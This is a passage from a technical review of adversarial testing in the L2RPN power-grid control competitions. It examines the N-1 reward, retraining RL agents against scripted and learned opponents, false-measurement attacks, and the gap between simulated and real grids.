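Here n is the number of attackable lines, S₁ is the lowest score and Sₙ is the highest. The parameter λ sets how much weight the worst results get. Every line counts equally when λ is 0, but when λ is very large, almost all the weight is on the worst result, so one dangerous line is enough to reduce the reward to nearly zero.

Omnes and colleagues chose λ so that the worst 20% of the lines carry 95% of the weight. With ten attackable lines, those are the two worst. If each weight is q times the one before it, the condition is

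(1 + q) / (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹) = (1 − q²) / (1 − q¹⁰) = 0.95

Since q¹⁰ is negligible, q² is about 0.05 and q about 0.224. By definition q = exp(−λ/9), so λ is about 13.5.

The first four weights are then 1, 0.224, 0.05 and 0.011, and all ten add up to about 1.29. A grid reaches this maximum if it can lose any of the ten lines without an overload. One dangerous line puts a zero in first place, which removes 78% of the maximum, and a second leaves 5%. With k dangerous lines, the share that remains is roughly q to the power of k.

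| Dangerous lines out of ten | All lines count equally | N-1 reward | Only the worst line counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.06% | 0% |

The N-1 reward was meant as a compromise between the other two measures, but with only ten lines it is much closer to the stricter one. An agent's average mainly reflects how often the grid could have lost any single line, or any with one exception, without an overload. Reducing the number of dangerous lines from five to three makes the grid safer but raises the reward by only about one percentage point, while going from one to none raises it by 78.

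The measure also does not reflect how bad an overload is. One line at 101% of its limit counts the same as several lines at twice their limits, although an agent could often correct the first problem in a single step and might be unable to correct the second.

### Which agents prepared the grid

Omnes and colleagues calculated the N-1 reward for several agents on the 24 test weeks of the robustness track. They switched the opponent off because the simulated losses already took its place.

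Baidu's agent led at all times of the week and in almost every scenario. For each of the ten attackable lines, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under Baidu's agent than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. But in several weeks with high demand, no agent kept the grid secure for long.

The other two robustness-track agents, binbinchen and lujixiang, were disappointing. They did about as well as the baseline, except on some nights when binbinchen was slightly better. The WCCI agent zenghsh3 was a little worse than the rest in almost all scenarios.

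Without attacks, the baseline does little except reconnect lines after maintenance or an overload, so it leaves the substations in their original layout. Its reward is therefore a rough measure of how secure the grid is in that layout. binbinchen acts only when a line reaches 90% of its limit, so it also leaves the grid unchanged most of the time, which probably explains the similar results. Such a threshold limits what an agent can learn from an opponent, because the agent cannot rearrange the substations while every line is below the threshold, however often it loses reward for a poorly prepared grid.

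Marot and colleagues say such rules were common among the leading teams, so Baidu's agent may not have acted much earlier than the others. It may instead have chosen remedies that left the grid safer for the following hours.

Training may have encouraged Baidu's agent to make changes that prevent a blackout hours later, even if they bring no immediate benefit. The team rewarded the agent simply for how long it survived, and evolutionary training can judge a neural network by the result of a complete run, which such changes improve.

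Omnes and colleagues believe that their opponent helped make Baidu's agent robust, but two other teams had access to the same opponent and their agents showed no clear sign of being prepared for attacks. Practice against this opponent was evidently not enough. Baidu's team would have had to train the agent again with the same method but without attacks to find out whether the practice was necessary.

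Some of Baidu's lead may also come from avoiding blackouts for longer. Omnes and colleagues do not explain how their averages treat the time after a blackout. If they count it as zero, an agent gains simply by lasting longer. If they leave it out, agents that fail early are judged only on the first part of a difficult week.

### Preparing for an attack and recovering from one

The simulated disconnections test only how well the agent prevents overloads, because they measure overloads before the agent can respond. For example, two parallel lines at 60% of their limits both count as dangerous because losing one overloads the other. In the competition, the agent would have about ten minutes to relieve the remaining line and would lose no points if it succeeded.

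The N-1 reward therefore corresponds to the strict standard of N-1 security without corrective actions, so binbinchen could take second place in the competition without preparing the grid any better than the baseline. Under attack, binbinchen scored 52 and the baseline 11. Most of that difference must come from repairing overloads, though not necessarily those caused by attacks, since the gap between the two agents was almost as wide without attacks.

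Omnes and colleagues left a measure of corrective ability for future work. One way to measure it would be to disconnect each line in simulation for four hours, let the agent respond, and check whether the grid survives.

Simulating ten losses at every step of the 24 weeks would add about 480,000 calculations, which would take 13 minutes on the organisers' fast simulator. Following each loss for 48 steps would take about 23 million calculations, or ten hours, plus the agent's own computing time. If the organisers tested only one step per hour, these longer simulations would take under an hour.

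An agent needs to be able both to prepare for an attack and to recover from one. Only preparation helps when a second line trips immediately, but if the overload is moderate, an agent that recovers quickly may do just as well as one that prepared for hours. We can't separate the two abilities by counting how often an agent survives attacks, or from the results that Pan's team obtained by retraining an agent.

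### Retraining one agent against different opponents

Pan and colleagues retrained the KAIST agent. For the other agents, they either had no training code or considered the performance not comparable.

They first trained the agent without attacks for 100 epochs, each a round of collecting experience and updating the neural network. Then they trained it for another 100 epochs while a fixed opponent attacked the grid. They did this separately with a random opponent, a load-weighted opponent and a learned opponent.

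Starting with an agent that could already run the grid helped a great deal. Pan and colleagues found training under attack difficult when they began with random parameters. An untrained agent that has a blackout after almost every attack probably gets few chances to discover a good response.

The researchers tested the trained models on ten scenarios, again with attacks every 50 steps. They evaluated each model three times and kept the lowest score. The table shows the average score for three models of each kind, with the steps survived in brackets. An agent that does nothing and is not attacked scores 0.

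| Opponent used in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Load-weighted attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 (738) | -72.1 (65) | -72.9 (44) | -76.5 (46) |
| Random | 42.2 (746) | -60.2 (102) | -51.4 (141) | -85.7 (24) |
| Load-weighted | 44.9 (776) | -69.3 (91) | -54.9 (108) | -82.8 (39) |
| Learned | 56.3 (864) | -24.1 (308) | -16.3 (419) | -39.0 (333) |

Training against the two scripted opponents did little to make agents more robust. It improved the score under load-weighted attacks by about 20 points, but the gains under random attacks were small compared with the reported errors. Against the learned opponent, both versions scored lower than the agent trained without attacks. The version trained on random attacks scored 9 points lower, which is more than the statistical uncertainty, but the decline for the load-weighted version is within it.

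Training against the learned opponent worked far better. The agent trained this way gained between 38 and 57 points under the three kinds of attack and survived five to ten times as long. It was the only version that completed all ten scenarios when there were no attacks.

This casts some doubt on the organisers' explanation for the success of the robustness-track agents. Their opponent was also scripted and favoured heavily loaded lines, and training against such an opponent made little difference in Pan and colleagues' experiments. However, the competition's opponent differed in that it compared each line with its usual loading and attacked only once a day, so agents had time between attacks to recover and to see the consequences of their actions. Pan and colleagues also retrained only one type of agent, and another might have learned more from scripted attacks.

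Training against the learned opponent seems to have made the agent more generally robust. The retrained agent survived about 308 steps of random attacks, or roughly six attacks, though it had never met random attacks in training. The original agent lasted 65 steps, so it usually failed after one or two attacks. Random attacks would rarely have ended its runs so quickly if only one attackable line had been dangerous. The retrained agent must therefore have learned to cope with losing several different lines, not just the one the opponent attacked most.

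The agent was still far from safe. All its scores under attack were negative, meaning it did worse than a do-nothing agent does on a grid without attacks. Against the learned opponent, it lasted less than 28 hours of a three-day scenario.

### Whether the extra training explains the gains

An agent can also improve just by training longer. Pan and colleagues describe two stages of 100 epochs for the retrained agents, but do not say how long the comparison agent trained. Without attacks, the comparison agent has exactly the same score, survival time and errors as the original KAIST agent in their earlier experiment, which used the policy that won the competition. The comparison agent therefore probably did not train for the additional 100 epochs.

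The versions trained against scripted opponents went through the same two stages, but their scores without attacks rose only to 42.2 and 44.9. This is partial evidence that 100 more epochs alone were not enough to reach 56.3.

The comparison lacks an agent that trained for another 100 epochs without attacks. Such an agent might learn more about ordinary operation than agents whose runs keep ending in blackouts, so the 15-point gain without attacks is less certain than the gains under attack. The gains under attack are also much larger than any the scripted opponents produced.

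### Why the opponent stayed fixed

The agent improved while its opponent stood still, so its score of -39.0 probably does not show the worst that a learned opponent could do. In principle, robust training means solving

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

where θ stands for the parameters of the agent, θ′ for those of the opponent, and J for the agent's expected total reward. The solution is the agent that does best against whichever opponent is worst for it.

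A method called robust adversarial reinforcement learning tries to find this agent by training the two programs in turn. The opponent learns while the agent is frozen, then the agent learns while the opponent is frozen, and the cycle repeats. Pan and colleagues solved an easier problem, in which θ′ stays the same throughout:

max over θ of J(θ, θ′)

They chose it because alternating training had been slow in earlier experiments and had not made agents more robust.

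Training the agent and the opponent in turn can produce a cycle that doesn't make the agent more robust. Suppose the opponent keeps cutting line A, and the agent learns to prepare by moving power from A to line B. The opponent then learns to cut B, so the agent moves the power back and A becomes the best target again. Both programs adapt successfully in every round, but losing the worst line may be as dangerous at the end as it was at the beginning.

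With a fixed opponent, the agent faces the same problem throughout training, and standard methods work well. But if the agent learns to move power from line A to line B, the opponent keeps cutting A. The agent's score improves, and a test against the same opponent cannot reveal that B is now the weak point. In the experiment, the agent also improved against random and load-weighted attacks, which would sometimes hit B. Training therefore probably did not just move the weak point from one line to another, though the agent could still have a rarer weakness.

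Pan and colleagues could have checked for a new weakness by freezing the retrained agent and training a new opponent against it with their existing method. If the agent's survival had fallen back to 46 steps, the retraining would mostly have replaced one weakness with another. If the agent had still lasted about 300 steps, the case for adversarial training would be much stronger. Developers could also keep the old opponents and train the agent against all of them, so that learning to handle attacks on one line does not make it worse at handling attacks on another.

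### Later results on smaller grids

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether training against an opponent helps even when the test has no attacks. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) found that it can. They used Grid2Op's smallest grid, which has five substations. They trained agents on 18 scenarios, with or without an opponent, and tested them on two others.

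The main measure is the number of training steps an agent needs before it can complete a scenario without attacks and never fails it again in later checks. Training lasted six million steps, and an agent that never reached this point scored six million. The table shows this measure in millions of steps, averaged over five runs on one of the two test scenarios. The three kinds of agent differ in how they represent the grid.

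| Representation of the grid | Trained without an opponent | Trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| List of measurements | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| Graph of connected substations | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Graph of all elements | 1.60 | 0.12 |

Agents that trained against an opponent learned to run the grid two to 13 times faster in this scenario, though a single run may account for much of the largest ratio. Without an opponent, agents using the graph of all elements needed an average of 1.60 million steps, with a standard deviation of 2.47 million. These figures are what one would expect if four of the five runs needed about half a million steps and the fifth never succeeded. In that case, the four successful runs would still have taken about four times as long as the runs with an opponent.

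Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues point out that an agent trained on fixed data keeps encountering the same situations, and that an opponent adds variety. The added variety may have mattered more in their experiment than it would have in the competition. They had 18 one-week training scenarios, whereas participants in the robustness track could download data equivalent to at least 48 years.

The experiment does not show that training against an opponent made agents better at surviving attacks. The researchers tested their best opponent-trained agents under attack but did not report the same test for agents trained without an opponent. They also interpret steadier rewards during training as a sign of more robust policies, but steady rewards do not guarantee that an agent can survive the loss of a line.

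van der Sar and colleagues made the missing comparison on a grid with 14 substations. They trained agents with PPO, with and without an opponent, and tested both kinds in both conditions, using five random seeds each.

| Test | Trained without an opponent | Trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks: scenarios completed | 78.6% | 35.4% |
| No attacks: steps survived | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Attacks: scenarios completed | 0% | 0% |
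| Attacks: steps survived | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Here, training against an opponent made the agents at most slightly more robust and much worse at ordinary operation. The gain under attack was about seven hours, from 31 to 38, in scenarios that lasted roughly four weeks. Even this gain may be due to chance, and checking that would require the results for the individual seeds.

The comparison is not quite fair to the agents trained under attack, because the two groups had different training settings. The agents trained with the opponent made 15 passes over each batch of experience instead of five, and received a small bonus for varying their actions. In the test without attacks, they used about 81 different substation changes, while the others used 28. This suggests that they had not settled on a reliable set of remedies.

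The opponent may also have been too strong for the agents to learn from. Its attacks ended every test run, usually within two days. If training went similarly, the agents got little practice on the remaining weeks, which would explain why they later struggled in those weeks even without attacks. Van der Sar and colleagues note that another research team found this grid almost impossible to operate after losing certain lines. They recommend repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent.

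Differences in training may help explain why these results differ from those for the KAIST agent. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout and introduced the opponent only after 100 epochs of ordinary training. The agents on the 14-substation grid had no such preparation. An opponent may be most useful once an agent can run the grid without one, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

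When van der Sar and colleagues trained agents under attack for five times as long, survival under attack rose only from 5.7% to 6.0%. Simple design choices had larger effects. Letting the agent wait until a line reached 99% of its limit, instead of 95%, before acting raised survival to 7.0%, and combining the best choices raised it to 8.6%.

One rule also recovered about half of the performance that agents lost in ordinary operation when they trained against an opponent. The rule restored the original substation layout whenever all lines were below 95% of their limits. Agents that trained under attack with this rule completed between 55% and 60% of the attack-free scenarios.

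Even the best of the trained agents did not outperform a greedy agent that learns nothing. Whenever a line comes close to its limit, the greedy agent simulates the available actions and picks the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading.

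## What the attacks leave out

In the 2020 test, an agent had to cope with the loss of ten particular lines, one at a time, on a grid where every instrument and switch worked. The organisers left out other dangers, some deliberately. Most of these omissions make an agent look safer than it is, but a few make it look weaker.

### Lines and power plants that the opponent never disconnects

The opponent could disconnect only 10 of the grid's 59 lines. Operators usually prepare for the loss of any line or transformer, according to Grid2Op's developers, and of power plants too, according to Omnes and colleagues. The opponent never attacked the grid's 22 generators. When a large plant trips, other plants have to replace its output at once, which can change the flows across the whole grid.

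Results for ten lines are also weak evidence about the other 49. Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of only the ten attackable lines. They found that Baidu's agent made each loss less likely to cause an overload, but this does not support their conclusion that the agent had become robust "in the whole grid". Training against this opponent even gives an agent an incentive to move power onto lines that the opponent never cuts, which could make losing one of those lines more dangerous.

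The grid can probably lose any of the ten maintenance lines more easily than an average line, since planners avoid scheduling maintenance on lines the grid cannot do without. Some of the other 49 may be the only supply to a group of consumers, and no agent could survive losing one of those. A fair test of all 59 lines would have to identify those lines first.

Such a test would take about 77 minutes on the organisers' fast simulator, since simulating the loss of every line at every step of the 24 weeks requires about 2.9 million calculations. Omnes and colleagues left a longer list of attackable lines to future work. In the 2026 competition, the opponents could attack 22 of 186 lines, an even smaller share than in 2020.

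### One loss at a time

In 2021, the organisers let attacks last from two to eight hours but kept to one line per attack. Marot and colleagues explain in their paper on that competition that disconnecting several lines at once would have been too aggressive.

European operators have to consider some multiple losses. The EU's System Operation Guideline, a regulation from 2017, divides losses into three classes:

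- An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single element, such as a line or a generating unit. Operators always have to prepare for it.
- An exceptional contingency is the simultaneous loss of several elements from a common cause, for example when a tower carrying two lines collapses. Operators have to prepare for it when the weather or operating conditions make it much more likely, or when its impact would be high.
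- An out-of-range contingency includes simultaneous losses with no common cause. Operators do not normally have to prepare for these.

The 2020 opponent therefore covers part of the first class and none of the second. Operators don't promise to withstand three unrelated losses, so an agent shouldn't be faulted for failing after them. But a real operator's list includes the loss of two lines on the same tower, so an agent that has never faced this has not been tested on the full list.

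The regulation also requires operators to return the grid to a normal state as soon as possible after a loss, so that it can withstand the next one. The competition gave agents little reason to do this. The opponent could not begin a new attack while one was under way, so an agent could use up the grid's spare capacity for four hours without any risk from the opponent. Only maintenance or an overload could disconnect a second line during that time.

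Later competitions allowed attacks to overlap, but overlaps may be too rare to test much. In the 2026 edition, each of the three regional opponents was due to attack for about two hours in every 32. If their timetables are independent and every planned attack takes place, at least two lines are under attack at once for about 1.9 hours a week, and all three for two or three minutes.

In practice, the overlap was probably even smaller. The timetables contain almost 16 attacks a week, but when Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran their agent without deliberately opening lines, it faced only about three per scenario. Its 89% completion rate in those runs therefore mostly measures how well it handles losing one line at a time.

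### Attacks at every step

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 study by Peter and Korkali, describes a far harsher test. They used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, raised its load by 25%, and began each run with one to five lines missing. Their opponent could then act at every five-minute step and disconnect all heavily loaded lines at once.

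The agent had two learned policies, one for ordinary operation and one that took over when any line exceeded a loading threshold. The researchers compared it with a grid that had no agent. Higher scores appear to mean better survival.

| Lines missing at the start | Possible combinations | With the agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
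| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

These results may be misleading. The agent did better with five lines missing than with one, although losing a quarter of the lines on such a small grid should make its task much harder. Peter and Korkali do not mention any rule against reconnecting lines, so the agent may have reconnected them. They also report no comparison with an agent that only reconnects lines, which would have been useful.

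Under the published formula, the opponent disconnects every heavily loaded line or, if there are none, every attackable line, which in this study means every line in the grid. A grid with no heavily loaded lines would then black out immediately. That does not fit the agent's high scores, so the program presumably did something milder.

Harsher attacks don't always make a better test. If every agent fails within hours, nobody can tell from the results which one handles a plausible emergency best. Van der Sar and colleagues report that their agents struggled on a grid of the same size in the adversarial settings they tested. A more useful test might add attacks on pairs of lines that share a tower or substation, and leave out combinations that no operator could survive.

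### A known opponent with a fixed rule

The rules on CodaLab specified a test against the disclosed opponent on hidden scenarios, which can expose an agent that relies too heavily on the data used during development. In their retrospective on the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues report that the team UN_aiGridOp lost ten points between the validation phase and the final test for this reason.

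The final test could not expose an agent that relied too heavily on the opponent's attack pattern, because the opponent was the same in both phases. Participants knew which ten lines the opponent could cut, how long each attack would last and how it chose its target.

An experiment from the 2021 competition gives an idea of how much just knowing which lines can be attacked can help. The organisers wrote a simple program to warn a human operator before a blackout. At first, it reacted only when one line was already disconnected and another was overloaded. With an agent that took no action, it sent a timely alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios. The organisers then let the program simulate the loss of each attackable line in advance, and the number of timely alarms rose to 21. With an agent that controlled the grid, the number rose from 10 to 13.

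A real operator does not receive a list of the ten lines that might fail. The program could simulate the loss of all 59 lines instead, but this would take almost six times as long. The extra simulations could also cause alarms about dangers the opponent never creates, and the competition limited how many alarms an agent could send.

Agents can also store remedies for particular attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found two attackable lines whose loss was especially dangerous, and stored a protective substation layout for each. This is sensible, and human operators also keep plans for known weak points. But success against those two losses does not show that the agent could find a remedy for losing a line its developers had not studied.

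A fixed rule suited the organisers' aim of treating all participants equally. An opponent that adapted to each agent would have made the leaderboard harder to interpret, because each participant would have faced a different test.

An opponent that follows a fixed rule can miss a rare weakness. Suppose an agent fails only if it loses one particular line between 18:00 and 20:00. The 2020 opponent picks that line about a tenth of the time and those two hours a twelfth of the time, so the chance of this attack on any given day is about 1 in 120. Over 168 days, there is about a 25% chance that the opponent never makes this attack. An attacker who knew about the weakness could disconnect the line on the first evening.

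The opponent's fixed rule does not seek out an agent's weak points. Failures caused by weather or ageing equipment don't either, so the rule models them better than it models the cyber-attacks that participants were invited to imagine in the CodaLab description. Retraining experiments have shown that an agent can improve against one opponent and get worse against another. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed rule with attackers that have explicit goals, information and resources, and that adapt their timing and targets to the agent.

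### What 168 attacks can show

With 24 weeks and about one attack a day, an agent faces at most about 168 attacks. No agent came close to surviving them all, but even a perfect record would leave a lot of uncertainty. If p is the chance that an attack causes a blackout, and the attacks are independent, the chance of surviving all 168 is (1 − p)¹⁶⁸. The highest p that a perfect record cannot rule out with 95% confidence solves

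(1 − p)¹⁶⁸ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.8%. With seven attacks a week, an agent at that limit would fail in about 12% of weeks. Over a year of daily attacks, it would cause about six blackouts.

The uncertainty is much larger for a single line, which receives only about 17 of the 168 attacks. A perfect record also becomes more convincing as the test grows:

| Attacks survived without a blackout | Upper limit on the failure rate per attack |
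|---|---|
| 17, about the number for one line | 16% |
| 168, the whole 2020 test | 1.8% |
| 10,933, about 30 years of daily attacks | 0.027%, or one blackout in ten years of daily attacks |

The organisers could have run the 30-year test. The competition allowed an agent 30 minutes to complete 24 simulated weeks, so 30 years would take at most about 33 hours. Producing enough scenarios was evidently possible too, since participants could download at least 48 years of training data.

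The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of a real agent's failure rate per attack. The winner, xd_silly, finished 16 of the 24 weeks, and Marot and colleagues list when each of the other eight ended. The agent ran the grid for about 132 days in total. At an average of one attack a day, it faced roughly 132 attacks, and it had eight blackouts. If attacks caused all of them, the failure rate was 6% per attack, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12%. The runner-up also had eight blackouts, in about 136 days, so the test could not separate the two agents on this measure.

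Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. Attacks in the same week share weather and demand, and the agent's response to one attack affects the state of the grid when the next arrives. These attacks therefore provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Other features of the test make agents look weaker than they would in everyday use. The organisers picked the 24 weeks by hand to include difficult situations, so the share of weeks that agents fail is not an estimate for an average year. They also cut each attackable line about once every ten days, far more often than a typical transmission line fails. If those ten lines together failed ten times a year, and 6% of those failures led to a blackout, there would be a blackout about every 20 months. A grid operator would still find that unacceptable, but it is much better than a blackout in a third of all weeks.

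### False measurements

During an attack, the agent still receives complete and correct readings from the grid. Real control rooms work with missing and faulty readings, and a cyber-attacker may also falsify them. False readings could lead even a capable agent to respond to a problem that does not exist.

Tjhay and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an existing agent on the 14-substation grid. They changed the numbers the agent received but left the grid itself alone. Over 35 runs of up to four weeks each, they compared three ways of doing this:

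1. Random errors imitated faulty equipment. Each error affected one reading for an average of 30 minutes, either setting it to zero or multiplying it by a random factor.
2. A calculated attack altered the readings at every step, by up to 10% each, to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive.
3. A learned attacker chose when to interfere. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or change readings by up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action.

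| False readings | Steps survived, compared with true readings | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a 20% chance of a new error at each step | About 95% | 6 |
| Calculated at every step | Over 90% | 2 |
| Learned | Under 30% | 53 |

Timing seems to matter more than the number of changed actions. When the researchers introduced a new random error at every step, the agent changed 34 actions per 1,000, and its performance fell much less than under the learned attack. The learned attack changed 53 per 1,000 and cut survival by more than 70%.

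Part of this damage may be easy to prevent, because readings of zero or enormous values are much easier to notice than changes of up to 10%. Tjhay and colleagues chose that limit because earlier research had found that operators' software for checking readings against one another could not detect changes within it. The study does not separate the effects of the conspicuous and subtle changes, so it is unclear how well the attacker would do if it had to stay hidden.

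Other studies also found that small errors can do harm when an attacker chooses them well. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), false data cut an L2RPN agent's average reward by over 75% and made it fail much sooner. The agents tested coped fairly well with random errors. Changing the readings by only 5% overall could lead to very different actions.

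*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested a learned controller that regulates voltage on a local distribution network with 123 connection points. It fed the controller false readings from two attacks, one that calculated them in a single step and one that refined them over several. The single-step attack reduced the controller's reward more, but the refined attack pushed voltages outside their limits far more often, even though it changed the readings less than half as much. Ranking attacks only by lost reward could therefore make the more dangerous one look milder.

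### Failed commands and wrong simulations

In the competition, any action within the rules takes effect immediately. On a real grid, a switch may jam or a message may not arrive. The agent would then lose five of the roughly ten minutes it has to clear an overload. If a remedy needs four switching actions and each works 95% of the time, the chance that all four work at the first attempt is 81%. Before the Italian blackout of 2003, several attempts to reconnect the first line to disconnect failed.

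Tjhay and colleagues also left out attacks on commands. They argue that the systems that operate switches have strong security, and that attackers know too little about the grid's layout to use those systems effectively. An attack on three Ukrainian distribution companies on 23 December 2015 is a counterexample. According to a 2016 alert by ICS-CERT, then the US government's cyber-security team for industrial control systems, the attackers opened circuit breakers through remote access to the companies' control systems. About 225,000 customers lost power.

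The attackers struck the three companies within 30 minutes of one another. They also made it harder to restore service by damaging devices that connected the control systems to substations and erasing data from computers. In L2RPN, the attacker disconnects one line and leaves the agent in full control of everything else. An agent's score therefore does not measure how it would act if the attacker were also sending commands, or if its own commands no longer reached the substations.

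The agent can also trust its simulator, which uses the same model of the grid as the test. All of the top ten agents in 2020 simulated their actions before using them, and Marot and colleagues write that the teams "did not totally trust" decisions based on learning alone. On a real grid, a simulation can be wrong because a load has changed unexpectedly or a switch is not in its recorded position.

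An experiment by Krame Kadurha and colleagues shows how valuable the simulated check can be. They used an optimisation program that plans generation and storage with simplified equations. On its own, the program completed only 70 of 764 scenarios. Their full agent, which checked the program's proposals in a more accurate simulation and could also change the grid's topology, completed 706. Without the program, the agent completed 631.

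The same agent also had a small modelling error during the competition. Because of how its code interacted with the platform, some of its approximate calculations kept using the grid's original topology after the topology had changed. It still completed 91% of the final scenarios, probably because it checked the resulting proposals in an up-to-date simulation. If that simulation had also used the wrong topology, the agent would have had no reliable way to detect a bad proposal.

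### Voltage, frequency and protection faults

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classifies the learning methods used in this field as solutions to steady-state problems. A steady-state simulator calculates how power flows once the grid has settled after a change. It does not model the seconds before that, when a real grid may already be collapsing.

The competitions only partly model voltage. Alternating-current grids need reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. If a region needs more than nearby equipment can supply, its voltage may collapse. The simulator calculates reactive power, and a run ends if the power-flow equations have no solution, which can be a sign of such a collapse. But the environment, rather than the agent, sets the voltages at the power plants, so the test does not show whether an agent could prevent a collapse. Agents can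 also look weaker because they lack voltage controls that human operators have.

Grid frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand. After a large power plant trips, the frequency starts to fall within moments, and automatic controls have to respond long before the simulator's next five-minute step. The simulator restores the balance without modelling this process. It also ends the run whenever the grid splits, although the separate parts of a real grid can sometimes keep operating.

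The L2RPN opponent also leaves out short circuits and relay errors, because it only disconnects the line. Many real line losses begin with a short circuit, which relays have to detect and isolate within a fraction of a second. If a relay fails, or disconnects a healthy line as well, one fault causes more than one loss.

The 2021 study *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* says its results should hold on real grids, partly because its test grids are approaching the size of real ones. But size is only part of the difference, and Van der Sar and colleagues still regard the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge.

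The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why that gap matters. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described a cascade driven by excessively high voltage in its factual report (2025). Power plants disconnected as the voltage rose, which pushed it up further and caused more plants to disconnect. The final collapse took less than a minute, which is shorter than a single L2RPN step.

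Shortly beforehand, operators had connected additional lines in Spain to calm oscillations on the grid. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. In L2RPN, reconnecting a line usually looks like an improvement because the current can spread over more lines. An agent trained only to keep lines below their thermal limits would not have learned that the same action could bring the grid closer to a blackout.
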